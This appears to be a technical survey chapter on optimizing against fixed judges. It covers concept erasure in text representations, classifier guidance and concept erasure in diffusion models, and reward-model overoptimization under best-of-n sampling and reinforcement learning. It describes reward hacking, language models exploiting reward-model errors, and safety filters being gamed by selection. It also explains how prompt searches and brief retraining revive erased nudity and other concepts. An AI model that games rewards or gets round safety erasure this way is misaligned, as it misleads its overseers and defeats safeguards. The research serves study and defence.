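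More targeted erasers also do less damage. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT by deleting 17 dimensions with LEACE, while iterative projection deleted 360 and still left some of that information readable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection protected word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection and disturbed their remaining structure less.

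Kumar and colleagues also criticize the refit test. If profession predicts gender, a new classifier can predict gender above chance from a representation that contains only profession. Even when the attribute is present, the main classifier may not use it. They prefer to test the main classifier on cases that break the usual correlation, such as male nurses, and compare its accuracy with a clean classifier's. The first objection is fair for unbalanced data, but it doesn't explain Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0%, because they had balanced race against the main task.

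### What newer methods can guarantee

Nonlinear erasers are meant to remove the information that nonlinear classifiers can still recover after LEACE. Akbari and colleagues tested several on three text datasets. They trained various nonlinear classifiers on the erased representations and reported the accuracy of the best one. The best earlier methods left the attribute predictable 12 to 14 percentage points above chance with BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance with BERT's original weights. Some of these methods map the representation into a richer space and erase linearly there, which protects against linear classifiers in that space but not against nonlinear ones. Akbari and colleagues' own method, which minimizes a measure of nonlinear dependence, came close to chance on all three datasets. It lost more task accuracy when the attribute and the task were more strongly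 correlated in the data.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a similar tradeoff, in which the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions. The standard version of the method succeeded only when it kept few. *MANCE* (2026) presents its refit results as measurements under one fixed protocol, which can't establish that the attribute is fully unrecoverable. Perfect erasure is possible in principle, but the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires the full distribution of representations, and the representations must take only finitely many values. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute while leaving the rest of the representation intact.

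Another limit applies even to linear classifiers. Suppose that a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. After LEACE, the averages for women and men must be equal. A linear score can then still carry information about profession only if it differs between women and men in the same profession, and that difference reveals gender to anyone who knows the profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for any two-valued task and attribute that are correlated. In hospital X-rays, a chest tube was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's alternative erases the attribute within each task group, but the task label still reveals some of it.

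Making the representation fully statistically independent of gender doesn't solve this problem either. Let profession and gender be independent coin flips, and let the representation be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The representation alone contains no information about gender, but anyone who also knows the profession can work out the gender every time.

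## Diffusion models: classifier guidance and concept erasure

People can check generated images by eye, which they cannot do with text representations. Developers can optimize an image generator against a fixed judge either by steering each image during generation or by changing the generator's weights so that it no longer produces a certain concept.

### Steering each image with a classifier

A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise they added. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise in the current image xₜ, and this prediction gives a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The program draws that image, xₜ₋₁, from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It repeats this step, for example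 250 times, until the image is clean.

*Classifier guidance* shifts each step towards a chosen class y. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noisy ImageNet photographs and drew each new image from

N(μ + sΣ ∇ log p(y | xₜ), Σ),

where p(y | xₜ) is the classifier's probability that the noisy image belongs to class y, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and s sets the strength of the guidance. Both networks keep their weights fixed during sampling, so the classifier is a frozen judge. The aim here is to add a property, such as a corgi, but the question is the same: the finished picture may contain a corgi or may only score as one.

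Dhariwal and Nichol began with a generator that had no information about classes and set the guidance strength s to 1. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they didn't look like that class. At larger strengths, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did match. Stronger optimization against this judge therefore made the images better examples of the intended class, which is the opposite of what happens when raw pixels are optimized against an ordinary classifier.

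Much of the difference comes from the generator. Guided sampling draws images roughly in proportion to

p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ,

where p(x) is the probability that the generator assigns to the image. Suppose a picture of a fox gets a probability of 0.3 for "corgi", and the same picture with adversarial noise gets 0.9. Real photographs don't contain such noise, so let the generator treat the altered picture as a million times less likely. At s = 1, the classifier favours the altered picture by only 3 to 1, and it almost never appears. At s = 10 the advantage is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, which still isn't enough. At s = 13 it is about 1.6 million to 1, and the altered picture becomes the likelier of the two. The generator makes adversarial solutions expensive, but a high enough strength can pay for them.

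Training the classifier on noisy images also helps. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved that if a classifier's loss never exceeds C, averaging it over random noise of size σ limits its slope to C√(2/π)/σ. Doubling the noise halves this limit, so a tiny change in the pixels can barely change the loss on a very noisy image. They also took 1,000 gradient steps from a random background without a diffusion model. The gradients of a noise-trained classifier produced patterns resembling the target birds, while those of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable.

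Some developers skip the special training and apply an ordinary classifier at each step to an estimate of the clean image. Shen and colleagues found that this guidance can fail even when the classifier's loss falls to a low level, as it did in one attempt to generate an "indigo bird". Averaging the gradient over random alterations of the image reduced this problem.

A generator that has learned what images look like can still be used to fool a classifier. *NatADiff* (2025) uses classifier gradients to guide a diffusion model toward adversarial images. Stronger guidance fooled the classifier more often, but too much made the images less natural.

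In ordinary use, the main drawback of high guidance strength is that the images become less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this on a generator that already received class labels. *Precision*, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 10. *Recall*, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, dropped from 0.63 to 0.52 and then to 0.32. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which depends on both, improved from 10.94 to 4.59 and then worsened to 9.11.

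### Quality scores that come from a classifier

Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Part of the case for guidance was that it improved the Inception Score and FID, the standard quality metrics, but both rely on Inception, an ImageNet classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that adding classifier gradients to an image resembles an adversarial attack, so guidance might improve these metrics by fooling the classifier behind them. The concern was reasonable because Santurkar and colleagues had obtained an excellent Inception Score by optimizing blurry images against a single robust classifier.

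To test it, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one network to predict noise both with a class label and without one, and during sampling they exaggerated the difference:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(xₜ, y) − w ε(xₜ).

Here ε(xₜ, y) is the predicted noise with the label, ε(xₜ) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. If the label raises the prediction for a pixel by 2 units, guidance with w = 3 raises it by 8. Because the two predictions come from an unconstrained network, their difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier.

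The metrics improved anyway. On 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet images, a guidance strength of w = 0.3 cut the FID from 7.27 to 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier, and raised the Inception Score from 82 to 158. At w = 4 the Inception Score reached 421, but the FID worsened to 21.53. Strongly guided samples also had saturated colours.

An attack on Inception is therefore not needed to explain why guidance improves the metrics, though it could still account for part of the gain from classifier guidance, since different causes can produce similar curves. Even without adversarial noise, the Inception Score has a weakness: it favors images that are easy to classify, and both kinds of guidance make images easier to classify. If a metric favors the same property as the judge, or has the same errors, it will rise with the judge's score whether or not the pictures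 are better.

Classifier-free guidance has since tended to produce better images than classifier guidance. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), this is because a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the class, while classifier-free guidance relies on a density that must account for the image's full structure.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, kept the classifier and made it harder to fool by training it adversarially on noisy photographs. They cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and loss stay the same, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that the gradients point in a useful direction. They also cite a proof that guidance at strengths other than 1 doesn't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution, which is why the product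 formula above is only a rough guide.

Using this robust classifier improved the FID only from 2.97 to 2.85, while precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Such small changes in classifier-based metrics would settle little, but Kawar and colleagues also showed people pairs of images made from the same class and random seed, one guided by each classifier. People clearly preferred the images guided by the robust classifier. Apparently, some of the ordinary classifier's influence on the image made no improvement that people could see. The survey compared only two kinds of guidance, so it can't show how much of the original gain over unguided images was real.

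### Erasing a concept from the weights

Guidance works only while somebody applies it, and anyone who has a model's weights can switch it off. Developers who release a text-to-image model therefore try to change its weights to stop it from, for example, drawing nudity or imitating a particular artist.

A common method reverses classifier-free guidance. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, which stay frozen, and θ those of a copy in training. For a prompt c such as "nudity", the copy learns to minimize

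‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − [ε_θ₀(xₜ) − η(ε_θ₀(xₜ, c) − ε_θ₀(xₜ))]‖²,

where η sets the strength of the erasure, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe it. The frozen model supplies the direction in which the word "nudity" would pull the image, and the copy learns to step the other way when it receives that word. The frozen model is thus the judge. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) works like this. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) instead computes new weights directly, in the layers that connect the prompt to the image, so that the concept's name leads to something else.

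This objective covers only what the model does when the prompt is c. Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity" and compared the model's noise predictions before and after. The predictions changed a good deal for "nudity" and "naked", but little for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The erased model still produced nudity 20% of the time on unoptimized test prompts, and 76% of the time when an automated search adjusted the prompts.

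### What recovery tests find

Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it but can still generate it. In destruction, training makes images of the concept improbable whatever the input. These correspond closely to hiding and removal.

They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator, to erase ten objects and three artistic styles. They then used separate classifiers to detect the erased concept in images from several tests. One test optimized the input until the concept came back. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. A third added extra noise at every step, so that sampling could move further from its usual path, and kept the result that best matched the concept.

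The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows how often the model drew unrelated concepts correctly.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimized input | Finishing an image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD, prompt layers only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD, main network | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
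| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, with negligible differences between them, but they differ widely on the other tests. UCE and both versions of ESD mostly hid the concepts. With these methods, the ordinary randomness of a standard sampler brought the concept back in 14% to 21% of images, without any search or extra noise.

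The results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. RECE repeatedly searches for inputs that revive the concept and edits the weights against them. Against RECE, a search over the wording of prompts revived the concept in only 7.2% of images, but a search over the model's numerical representation of the input revived it in 58.2%. STEREO also trains against prompts that an automated search finds. It held up well under both kinds of search, but the concept still appeared in 21.2% of images that the original model had begun generating.

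That last figure needs some caution because, after ten steps, the original model has already put part of the concept into the image, and the erased model may only be completing what is there. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test in which the erased model filled in a missing part of a picture. The classifier recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, but its input was the whole picture, most of which came from a real image of the concept. The filled-in parts are better evidence. The task-vector model, which had resisted optimized inputs, filled gaps in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with recognizable pieces of the painting.

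A similar doubt applies to optimized inputs, since a long enough search might find an input that makes a model draw a concept it never learned. The 0.6% for gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of images of the concept, suggests that the search can't do this for every model. But gradient ascent also left the model worst at drawing unrelated things, and a damaged generator will fail recovery tests for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. The three methods that best resisted the searches also did the most harm to the drawing of unrelated things. Even these methods didn't remove concepts completely. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church from the gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both kinds of search had failed.

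Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed the weights instead of the input. They erased ten objects and five styles from the same generator with ESD and UCE, then briefly retrained the erased models, either on a few pictures of the concept or with the erasing objective reversed to pull the model towards the concept. A separate classifier recognized the objects in 74.9% of the original model's images. After ESD the figure was 0.5%, and retraining raised it to 47.0% with pictures and 76.7% with the reversed objective. After UCE it was 11.2%, largely because golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of the images generated from prompts for them. Retraining raised it to 58.3% with pictures and 48.8% with the reversed objective. For the one object they timed, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes.

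Recovery this fast and complete makes it likely that the weights still held most of what the models needed to produce the concepts. Liu and Zhang don't compare the erased models with one that had never learned the concepts, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Their results for styles show that this can happen. They scored each picture by its similarity to a description of the style. For Caravaggio, the original model scored 0.226 and the ESD model scored 0.971 after retraining on pictures, whereas a model that had only regained its old ability would have scored about 0.226.

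More recent methods try to erase the whole concept instead of one word for it. *AEGIS* searches for an input near the centre of all the related words and steers the model away from it. Li and colleagues compared *AEGIS* with ten other methods for erasing nudity, using three searches for prompts that bring nudity back. After erasure with RECE, nudity returned in 87%, 73% or 13% of cases, depending on the search. With *AEGIS*, it returned in 12%, 8% and 4%, and the FID rose only from 16.7 in the original model to 17.4. With SalUn, the next best method, it returned in 20%, 11% and 7%, and the FID doubled to 33.6.

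These are large improvements, and two of the three searches succeeded more than half the time against most of the other methods. But *AEGIS* trains against prompts it finds by a similar search, so the tests are closer to its training objective than to that of a method like UCE. A different kind of test, such as brief retraining, would give better evidence of what is left in the weights.

Erasure can also leave a trace that has little to do with how well it worked. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of erased models with those of the public originals. Without generating any images, they could tell from the differences which concepts a developer had erased and how many. For twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they identified the exact set of erased objects in 98% to 100% of models on average. This is a problem for a developer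 who wants to keep the list private, for example because it names people who asked for protection. But it isn't evidence that the concepts are only hidden, because the differences would show that churches had been erased even if the new model could no longer draw a church.

### Reward models for image quality

Developers also train image generators against reward models that score how well a picture matches its prompt or how much people would like it. They try to reduce poor quality by raising the score. With a weak reward model, the score can keep rising while the pictures develop visible flaws.

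Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, first measured how often four reward models agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP, a general model of how well an image fits a text, agreed 60.3% of the time, while HPS, ICT and HP agreed 72.9%, 87.6% and 88.5% of the time. The team then trained a generator against CLIP alone and used the other three to score its images. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but the HPS score had fallen by 2.8% and the HP score by 4.4%, which suggests that people would have liked the images less.

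ICT, however, had risen by 6.2%. It matches people's judgments almost as often as HP does, but like CLIP it mainly measures how well the picture fits the text. Anyone who had chosen ICT as the only checker because of its accuracy would have concluded that the training was going well. The timing of a check could also mislead, because at step 200 CLIP's score was up by 3.4% and the other three had barely moved.

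The images may have matched their prompts better while becoming less attractive, in which case CLIP's score was partly right. Ba and colleagues call the result a conflict between goals, and they reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where the score rises but people find the images worse.

Ba and colleagues trace such cases to a second cause besides weak reward models. The best possible score differs from prompt to prompt, but the usual training objective pushes every image towards the same target. Suppose the best score an image could get for one prompt without exploiting the reward model's errors is 0.7, and the target is 0.9. The generator can then close the gap only by exploiting those errors, and the objective keeps pushing it to do so. They instead set a separate target for each prompt, based on the best scores among sample images. They also use a vision-language model to check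 for early signs of visual collapse. When it finds them, it drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator, because training seldom recovers once the damage is obvious.

Average scores can conceal the problem, so the paper reports how many images improved on several reward models at once. With its method, 48.0% improved on two reward models and only 17.1% on four. Human evaluators preferred the new method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons, which is stronger evidence because reward models had also guided the training.

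## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model

Reward models guide the training of both language models and image generators, and researchers have measured the effects of increasing optimization in detail for language models. The property to reduce is poor quality, meaning wrong, unhelpful or badly written answers. Moderate optimization usually reduces it, but stronger optimization can undo the improvement while the reward model's score keeps rising.

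### How developers train and use the judge

A reward model gives every answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

fits people's recorded choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only differences matter, so researchers can set the starting model's average score to zero.

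*Best-of-n sampling* selects the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights thousands of times, which can move the model much further from where it started.

The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π, where π₀ is the starting distribution over answers and π is the optimized one. If a model used to begin 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and now begins all of them that way, but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

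For best-of-n sampling, n alone gives the divergence. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Under that density log u averages −1/n, so the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Its derivation assumes that answers rarely repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the formula is accurate.

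### Measuring overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model against each frozen proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

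The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they reverse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result.

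As an example, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score is then d(1 − 0.2d).

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

In best-of-n sampling, four samples capture more than half of the best possible gain in gold score. The curve is so flat near its peak that 60,000 samples do about as well as 100. Wiping out the gain would take 200 billion samples, more than anyone would draw in practice. Reinforcement learning, however, can wipe it out in an ordinary training run. Under its formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance.

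Larger proxies and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a limit of, say, 10 nats restricts reinforcement learning more.

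These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 described a tornado. From the sponge to the tornado, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

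The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. It is a useful substitute for the truth, but it makes mistakes, and the experiment can't detect those that the gold model and the proxy share. Shared mistakes are likely, since the gold model labelled the proxies' training data and all the reward models are versions of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from applying to human raters. If people had done the checking, the gap between proxy score and true quality would probably have been wider.

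### How much of a gain is real

When true quality and the judge's error both follow bell curves, a fixed share of each gain in score is real, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis of Goodhart's law. To find the share, write the proxy score as X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is an independent error. Then X and X + Z are jointly normal, and the expected value of X rises in a straight line with the proxy score. The slope of the line is the covariance of X and X + Z, which is Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. The share of a proxy gain that is real is therefore

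Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the gold score has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the gold score's share of the total variance is 0.8. An answer that scores 5 points above the mean on the reward model is, on average, 4 points above the mean on the gold score, and the remaining point is error.

Because this share is always positive, the model can't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Either the error has a different distribution or it depends on the answer's quality.

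Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the first possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the judge's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If a model changes 1% of its answers to ones with errors above 1,000, its average score rises by about 15, while its divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats. Changing one answer in 100,000 to one with an error above a million raises the score by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that with heavy-tailed error, some policies can reach any average score with almost no divergence, even though their answers are no better than the starting model's.

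With a light tail, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same two changes each raise the average score by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing a KL penalty raises true quality without bound.

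Scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A separate search looked for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out rare extreme errors.

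If reward models are light-tailed, the more likely explanation for the decline is that error depends on quality, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favour. The decline can then occur even when every distribution is light-tailed, as in the following example. Suppose that 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, with true quality on a bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1), and that the judge scores them perfectly. The other 1% are nonsense with a true quality of −1, and the judge's scores for them scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The average true quality is 1.5 among answers that score above 1, and 2.2 among those above 2. It falls to 1.9 above 3 and to −0.4 above 4, where almost nine in ten of the answers are nonsense.

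Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. For example, length may stop being a sign of quality. This explanation fits their finding that larger proxies have a smaller β, since a larger model may generalize better to unfamiliar answers.

In the terms used for rewritten comments, the early part of the curve shows partial removal, because poor quality decreases, but by less than the score suggests. Past the peak, answers get worse as the score continues to rise.

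### Optimizing without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment* methods train the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward for an answer y, where β is a constant, and adjusts the weights until these rewards fit people's choices. These methods use no frozen judge whose flaws the model could exploit, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

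Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three direct methods, each at seven strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, win rates rose and then fell. The models allowed to move furthest often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves when the win rate replaced the gold score, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

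A model's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implicit reward predicted people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in win rate to a lack of constraints. The preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and many models fit them equally well, including models that put a lot of probability on answers no one has rated. The fixed set of comparisons therefore has the same weakness as a frozen judge.

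If the comparisons are the limit, collecting more of them should allow more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The largest possible gain is then roughly

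σ√(2 · min(K, log(pM))).

The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of m random draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, contain no information about any others, so one can do no better than picking the best of the relevant answers among them.

In practice, K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one adds more optimization than the comparisons can support. More data also raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

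Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gold model and the proxies came from different model families, which reduces one source of shared error, though the gold model again supplied the labels. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, the square-root form fitted better when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to M, or to the square root of M, fitted much worse in every case. The experiments only sampled and reweighted existing answers, so the formula still needs to be tested on models trained by reinforcement learning.

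### Making best-of-n sampling safer

Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems against the known solutions, so they don't need a gold model that might share the judge's mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew n answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter model and let a fixed reward model choose one. As n increased, the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512.

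Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar kinds of answers, and they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. With this correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding unusual answers, whatever their reward score. On a set of hard reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics the small network was trained on, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%. Accuracy ended at 11.0% with the corrected score and at 22.1% when picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward, so using the reward model did harm on these tasks even with the correction.

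Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to plain best-of-n sampling. They measure success by how often the chosen answer is truly better than an ordinary one, and they assume that the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly. They prove that best-of-n sampling is then as good as any method if n is well chosen. Choosing n well requires some evidence of quality from outside the judge, because the judge's own score keeps rising with n. They also give a variant that penalizes raising any answer's probability beyond a set multiple, and prove that its performance doesn't decay as n grows.

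Selection can also exploit a judge that isn't the target of the optimization. Some developers discard answers that a safety filter rejects, then choose the highest-scoring answer from the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that the filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and that maximizing the reward can make those answers more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1% of the accepted answers are unsafe, and the reward model tends to score those highly because they comply more fully with requests. A thousand accepted answers would include about ten unsafe ones, and the highest-scoring answer may well be one of them.

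### What a KL penalty does

In reinforcement learning, the standard precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). This has the same form as classifier guidance for images, in which a generator's probabilities held back the classifier's influence. With β = 0.5, an extra 2 points of reward make an answer about 55 times as likely relative to others, whether or not it deserves the points.

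Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made the gold score settle sooner. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point in theory, arguing that a KL penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward.

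A model can also exploit some faults with little KL divergence from the reference model. *ARMOR* (2026) observes that this can happen when the model collapses onto a few shortcuts that the reference model already uses. If a shortcut appears in a tenth of the reference model's answers, using it every time adds at most 2.3 nats of divergence. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also discourages useful changes.

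The penalty is low because it averages over the new model's answers, so answers the model has stopped writing barely affect it. Averaging over the old model's answers gives a very different number. According to the bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), best-of-1,400 sampling has a divergence of at most 6.2 nats when averaged over the new model's answers and at most 1,392 nats when averaged over the old model's. *ARMOR* tracks both divergences for this reason.

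Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training, and that several recent models were trained without it when a fixed rule checked the answers. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward model. They suggest instead keeping the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, because if two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy near such a peak tends to have large gradients, so they penalize the size of the gradient.

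In the experiments, the reward was less accurate where gradients were large, and the new penalty gave better results than a KL penalty. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. The method also doesn't deal with errors that are spread out evenly. For example, if a reward model adds a little for every extra sentence, there is no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

### When refreshing the reward model helps

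None of these precautions corrects the judge. Collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers does, because it adds training data in the region where optimization has made the old judge unreliable. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score should be

d(α − β log d + β log k).

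With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 10 goes far past its peak and ends at 0.8, whereas four stages end at 6.3. The formula assumes every new reward model is as good as the first and distances add across stages. It must fail for large k because it predicts unlimited gains.

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gains levelled off after about three rounds, which suggests that the limit is reached early. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances. The best results came from training each new judge on the comparisons from all rounds up to that point. Combining the successive judges did no better than using the newest one, at least when the judges were small.

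Wolf and colleagues also had to discard the optimized model after each round and start again from the original. When they continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the judge kept improving. One reason is that long optimization had made its answers less varied, so a better judge had little to choose between. Refreshing the judge is therefore better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it.

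Updating the reward model frequently isn't enough either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) presents a method that alternates between updating the reward model and the language model. The paper reports that earlier methods that learn from fresh feedback in this way collapsed after some number of batches. Stopping before the collapse, or training more slowly to delay it, led to worse performance than the paper's own method achieved.

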